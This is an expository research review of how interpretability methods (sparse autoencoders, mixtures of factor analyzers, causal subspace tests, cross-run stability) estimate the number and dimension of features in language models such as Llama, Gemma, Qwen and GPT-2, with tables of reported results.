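The representation of years can reasonably be counted as one feature or two. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* plots the years in Llama 3.1 8B as a single helix. But most of the SAEs it examined had some directions that responded to a year's last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Across all the years of a century, the last digit and the decade are independent, so if the model keeps them in separate subspaces, they count as two features under the definition of Engels and colleagues.

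Since standard clustering gives each activation only one label, the same paper groups SAE directions instead. It estimates a coupling for each pair of directions, which is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other, after accounting for all the other directions. Directions with strong couplings of either sign go in the same group. In Llama, this method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The method identifies candidate features but doesn't estimate how many there are in total.

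### A test on data built from sums

Fel and colleagues compared several methods on synthetic activations built from known features. They placed 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of four features, with no noise. For each feature, they found the group whose activity best predicted when the feature was present, then measured how much of the feature's variance that group reproduced.

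| Method | Share of variance recovered per feature |
|---|---|
| Three block-sparse dictionaries | 0.93–0.97 |
| SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |
| The same mixture with its subspaces added | 0.88 |
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 |

The SAE scored low partly because the scoring rule allowed it only as many directions as the feature had dimensions, so variance carried by any further directions did not count.

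A **mixture of factor analyzers** is the region-based model of *From Directions to Regions*. It assumes that each activation comes from a single region $c$:

$$x = \mu_c + W_c z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_c$ span its subspace, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If several regions could have produced the activation, the model averages their reconstructions, using weights that add up to one.

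Averaging reconstructions cannot reproduce their sum. If two regions are centred on the origin, one along the $x$-axis and one along the $y$-axis, they reconstruct the activation $(3,2)$ as $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. These add up to $(3,2)$, but every weighted average of them lies on the line segment between them, which does not contain $(3,2)$.

Fel and colleagues therefore kept the mixture's subspaces, but for each activation they selected several that fit well and solved for the coordinates in all of them together, with an optional short round of further training. This raised the score from 0.38 to 0.88, so the mixture had learned useful subspaces even though its assumption about the data was wrong. They call the change a heuristic because adding regions together has no justification in a model that uses one region at a time.

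Because the data came from the sum model, the test shows which methods can recover a sum, but not whether real networks produce one. Both papers that use this model present it as a hypothesis. A method could also achieve high recovery without matching the number or dimensions of the features. The best version of one block-sparse design had 256 groups of four directions, while the data had 128 features of at most three dimensions.

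Evidence from real activations is mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture explained about 55 percent of the variance, while most of the SAEs explained around 85 percent. The mixture explained about 47 percent on the synthetic sums, so we would expect a low figure if Llama's activations were sums. But a mixture would also explain little of the variance in a true union if its regions had too few dimensions.

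### Regions in two language models

The best argument for a union is what regions can do in practice. *From Directions to Regions* fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations per mixture. Every region had ten dimensions, a compromise between capturing local variation and keeping training manageable. The experiment shows what happens as the number of regions grows, but it doesn't estimate their number or dimensions, because both were set in advance.

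The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error on Wikipedia text. Errors can be compared only within a row, because activations differ in scale between layers.

| Model and layer | Published SAE | 1,000 regions | 8,000 regions | 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
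| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

The largest mixture had lower reconstruction error than the SAE in two of the four layers, although the paper's text describes the SAEs' error as lower throughout. This weakens the argument that poor reconstruction rules out a union of subspaces. The gains shrink as regions are added, but in three of the layers the error was still falling at 32,000 regions, so the error doesn't identify a best number of regions.

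A language model labelled samples of the regions as narrow if they covered one specific pattern, such as the word "National" in different contexts, or broad if they covered a theme, such as films. In Gemma, larger mixtures had a clearly higher share of narrow regions. The share rose in Llama too, but most regions were still broad at 32,000. The mixtures kept dividing the space more finely as they grew. If each model had a natural set of regions, one would expect extra regions to eventually stay empty or duplicate existing ones.

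A single concept can span several regions. The researchers compared 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000 with their three nearest neighbours. For 61 percent, at least one neighbour had the same theme, and for 20 percent all three did. Separate regions for happiness and surprise, for example, belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Whether that neighbourhood contains one feature or several depends on how specific a feature has to be.

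Regions do give simple descriptions. An activation has only two parts, the region's centre and an offset within the region. The parts judged interpretable made up 96 percent of the total magnitude on average, compared with 29 percent for SAEs. But the standards differed, because annotators judged an offset by comparing the activation with its nearest and farthest neighbours in the region, while a language model judged SAE directions by whether their published descriptions matched the text.

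### Whether usefulness supports the chosen number

The researchers also tested whether the regions help locate information that a model uses. In one benchmark, RAVEL, the task is to find the part of an activation that determines a particular fact about a place, such as its continent. In another, the task is to find the part that tracks the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A supervised procedure selected the relevant parts of each decomposition. The researchers then changed only those parts and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended.

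Mixtures beat SAEs on all eight combinations of model and task, by 4 to 15 percentage points. A supervised method that searches directly for the right subspace did better than the mixtures on six of the eight. The researchers trained smaller mixtures for these tests, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. They tried two ranks for each and reported the best combination.

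Two further comparisons show how little the RAVEL scores reveal about the number of regions:

| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | Language | Country | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 86% | 64% | 60% | 80% |
| Centres only, no subspaces | 86% | 64% | 59% | 39% |
| One region with a subspace | as full mixture | as full mixture | as full mixture | 35% |

On RAVEL, a list of centres without subspaces works as well as a single subspace without division into regions. Both contain the necessary information, so success on the task isn't evidence for one over the other.

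The multiple-choice task is more informative, because one region with the same rank did much worse than the mixture. That rules out a single small subspace for this task, but it isn't evidence for 100 regions over 250. Some of the drop may come from having fewer directions, since the single region had 25 or 50 and even the smallest mixture had 2,500 in total.

Steering gave a similar result. The researchers pushed activations towards a region's centre and scored whether the model wrote fluently about the region's theme. On Gemma, the median score was about twice that of SAE directions. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except in layer 8. But steering with 32,000 regions worked no better overall than with 1,000. The researchers suggest that larger mixtures mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones, each of which still has a good description. Steering used only the centres, so it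 didn't test whether ten dimensions per region is right.

These results are good evidence that regions capture something the models use, but they only weakly support any particular number of regions, because several numbers were equally useful.

### How many dimensions a task needs

Causal tests look like a more objective way to fix a dimension: remove everything outside a subspace and see whether the model still works. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, developed such a test, which they call the **minimal viable subspace**. At a chosen layer, they replace each activation $h$ by

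$$\mu + UU^\top(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation on unrelated text and the columns of $U$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors. This keeps the variation in $k$ directions and removes the rest, at every token. They train $U$ so that the model's next-token probabilities on the task stay close to the original ones, and repeat the search for different values of $k$.

To compare ranks, they measure how much of the accuracy above chance survives:

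$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the subspace} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

The task was to judge whether a conclusion follows from a rule and a fact. For example, "If the desk is cool, then it is pink" and "The desk is pink" do not imply that the desk is cool. Two dimensions were enough in layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one was enough in layer 21 of Gemma 4 12B. The table averages the accuracy of the two models:

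| Test items | Original model | Only the subspace kept | Only the subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| New ways of phrasing the rule | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Invented words | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Chance is 0.5, so recovery was at least 98 percent in each case. Removing the subspace largely spared factual knowledge, memory for words and multiplication, while keeping only the subspace severely impaired them. Few estimates of dimension have such strong causal support. But the number is the rank required for this task at this layer, which can differ from the dimension of any feature.

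A task can need fewer dimensions than the feature it relies on. Suppose a model must classify days as weekend or not, and it represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a unit circle. Along the direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday, both have a coordinate of 0.90, and the next highest coordinate is 0.22. One dimension is therefore enough for the task, although the feature needs two. The logic task also has only two possible answers. Once a model has computed whether the argument is valid, a single direction can carry the result, however many dimensions the rule and the fact occupied earlier.

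The rank can also be larger than any one feature's dimension. To complete "Two days from Monday is", the model needs both the day and the number of days to add. This may be why Kean and Boix-Adsera generally needed more dimensions in earlier layers. Before the model has computed the answer, the subspace has to preserve everything later layers will use to compute it.

In the last layer tested in Qwen, a two-dimensional subspace again mattered for the logic task. Removing it reduced accuracy to zero on general-knowledge questions answered with "1" or "2", the labels used in the logic task, but had no effect on the same questions when the labels were "A" and "B". So this subspace mostly carried the answer label, unlike the two-dimensional subspace in layer 22.

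The procedure also does not guarantee the smallest rank. The result depends on how much recovery counts as enough, and Kean and Boix-Adsera call the rank they find an upper bound because the search may miss smaller subspaces. From layer 6 of Qwen onwards, one coordinate accounted for 99.98 percent of the variance, and the search stalled in layers 6 to 14 at every rank tested. Forcing two coordinates into the subspace, and counting them towards its rank, solved the problem in layer 6, so a failed search is not evidence that a rank is too small.

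That coordinate also shows that variance can be a poor guide to which subspaces matter. The stable rank in such a layer is almost exactly one, but the successful subspaces in later layers overlapped with the model's largest coordinates no more than expected by chance.

Adding up the ranks of several tasks doesn't give the number of features in a model, because different tasks may use the same directions. Finding the features would require knowing which directions the tasks' subspaces share, and would still miss any features used only in untested tasks.

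### Agreement between training runs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30 percent of their features. If activations contained a definite set of features, one might expect the runs to find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

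In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions, and measured how often each direction reappeared in the other SAEs. A direction counted as reappearing if another SAE had one within about 46 degrees of it. This threshold is loose, but unrelated directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions are almost never that close. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs.

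Each run produces an SAE with 16,384 directions, because the researchers set that number. About 4,000 of these are missing from any other given run, so two runs together contain roughly 20,500 different directions. Combining more runs gives a higher count.

Perhaps only the stable directions should count. Gerasimov and colleagues define these as the ones that reappear in at least 95 percent of runs. They found that stable directions carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Removing unstable ones did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many. But the number of stable directions depends on the kind of SAE:

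| How the SAE limits active directions | Average number active | Variance explained | Stable directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 62 | 83% | 13,300 |
| Keeps the strongest 32 | 32 | 86% | 10,100 |
| Keeps the strongest 64 | 64 | 89% | 8,600 |
| Keeps the strongest 80 | 80 | 90% | 8,200 |
| Learned thresholds | 93 | 90% | 9,900 |

All five rows are for the same layer of the same model, with dictionaries of the same size. The most stable SAE also reconstructs the activations least accurately, so choosing an SAE by its stability would mean accepting a worse fit.

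More training doesn't remove the disagreement. In the main setting, the share of directions that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more reproducible SAE by collecting the most stable directions from many runs, and it fitted the activations about as well as an ordinary one. When they trained it further, some of its directions drifted towards less reproducible ones, so reconstruction error evidently doesn't distinguish the reproducible solution from the others.

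### Stable subspaces with unstable directions

Different runs can find different directions that span the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence of this. The main directions in the span of one run's unstable features also captured most of the variation among the unstable features of other runs.

This is stronger evidence for a shared region of activation space than for small feature subspaces. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, or 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. That is lower than the 80 percent for stable features, but far higher than the two dimensions of a weekday plane. Agreement on a region of that size doesn't show how many smaller subspaces it contains.

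A synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues shows that even perfect agreement on a subspace could give the wrong count. They generated data from 100 directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were in general position, and SAEs found these in almost every run. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and each reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A researcher looking for reproducible objects would report 80 lines and one plane, although the data came from 100 separate directions. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of the 20 by using activations in which only one unstable feature was active, rather than the shape of the subspace.

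Stability alone doesn't establish a count, but it helps distinguish learned structure from artefacts of the method, so there is good reason to doubt an unstable count. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable directions fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of those directions could still score well.

### Changing the dictionary's width or the text

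Runs with the same settings can give similar results because they share the same assumptions. Every run of Huang and Hahn's method, for example, returns sizes that are multiples of the starting size. Changing the width of the dictionary is a stronger test, since the width limits the number of subspaces that can be found. If dictionaries with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 groups all used about 4,000 of them, and these spanned nearly the same subspaces each time, 4,000 would be a credible estimate.

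Existing results don't show such a plateau. Gerasimov and colleagues found both stable and unstable directions at every dictionary size they tried, and they cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that the features changed with dictionary size. The mixtures of regions also kept subdividing. For block-sparse dictionaries on DINOv3, the best group size shrank as the number of groups rose.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports one kind of agreement between different SAE designs. Their individual directions matched poorly, but their responses to activations that varied along a known shape were strongly aligned. This is encouraging for the study of known features, though some agreement is expected because, as the paper points out, any SAE that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve their arrangement. The researchers also chose the shapes in advance, so the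 result doesn't show that different SAEs would agree on how many shapes there are.

Gerasimov and colleagues gave all 96 SAEs the same activations in the same order, and Paulo and Belrose also kept the data fixed, so both measured only the effect of the starting weights. Changing the text could also change the count. A different sample would contain different rare features, and a different kind of text would change which features occur together. Two features that always appear together in legal documents might appear separately in ordinary conversation. The same model could then give two different counts, each correct for its own text.

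Jerpelea and Ananthram ran the closest existing test for subspaces. They used synthetic data, and the number of groups per feature often changed between runs.
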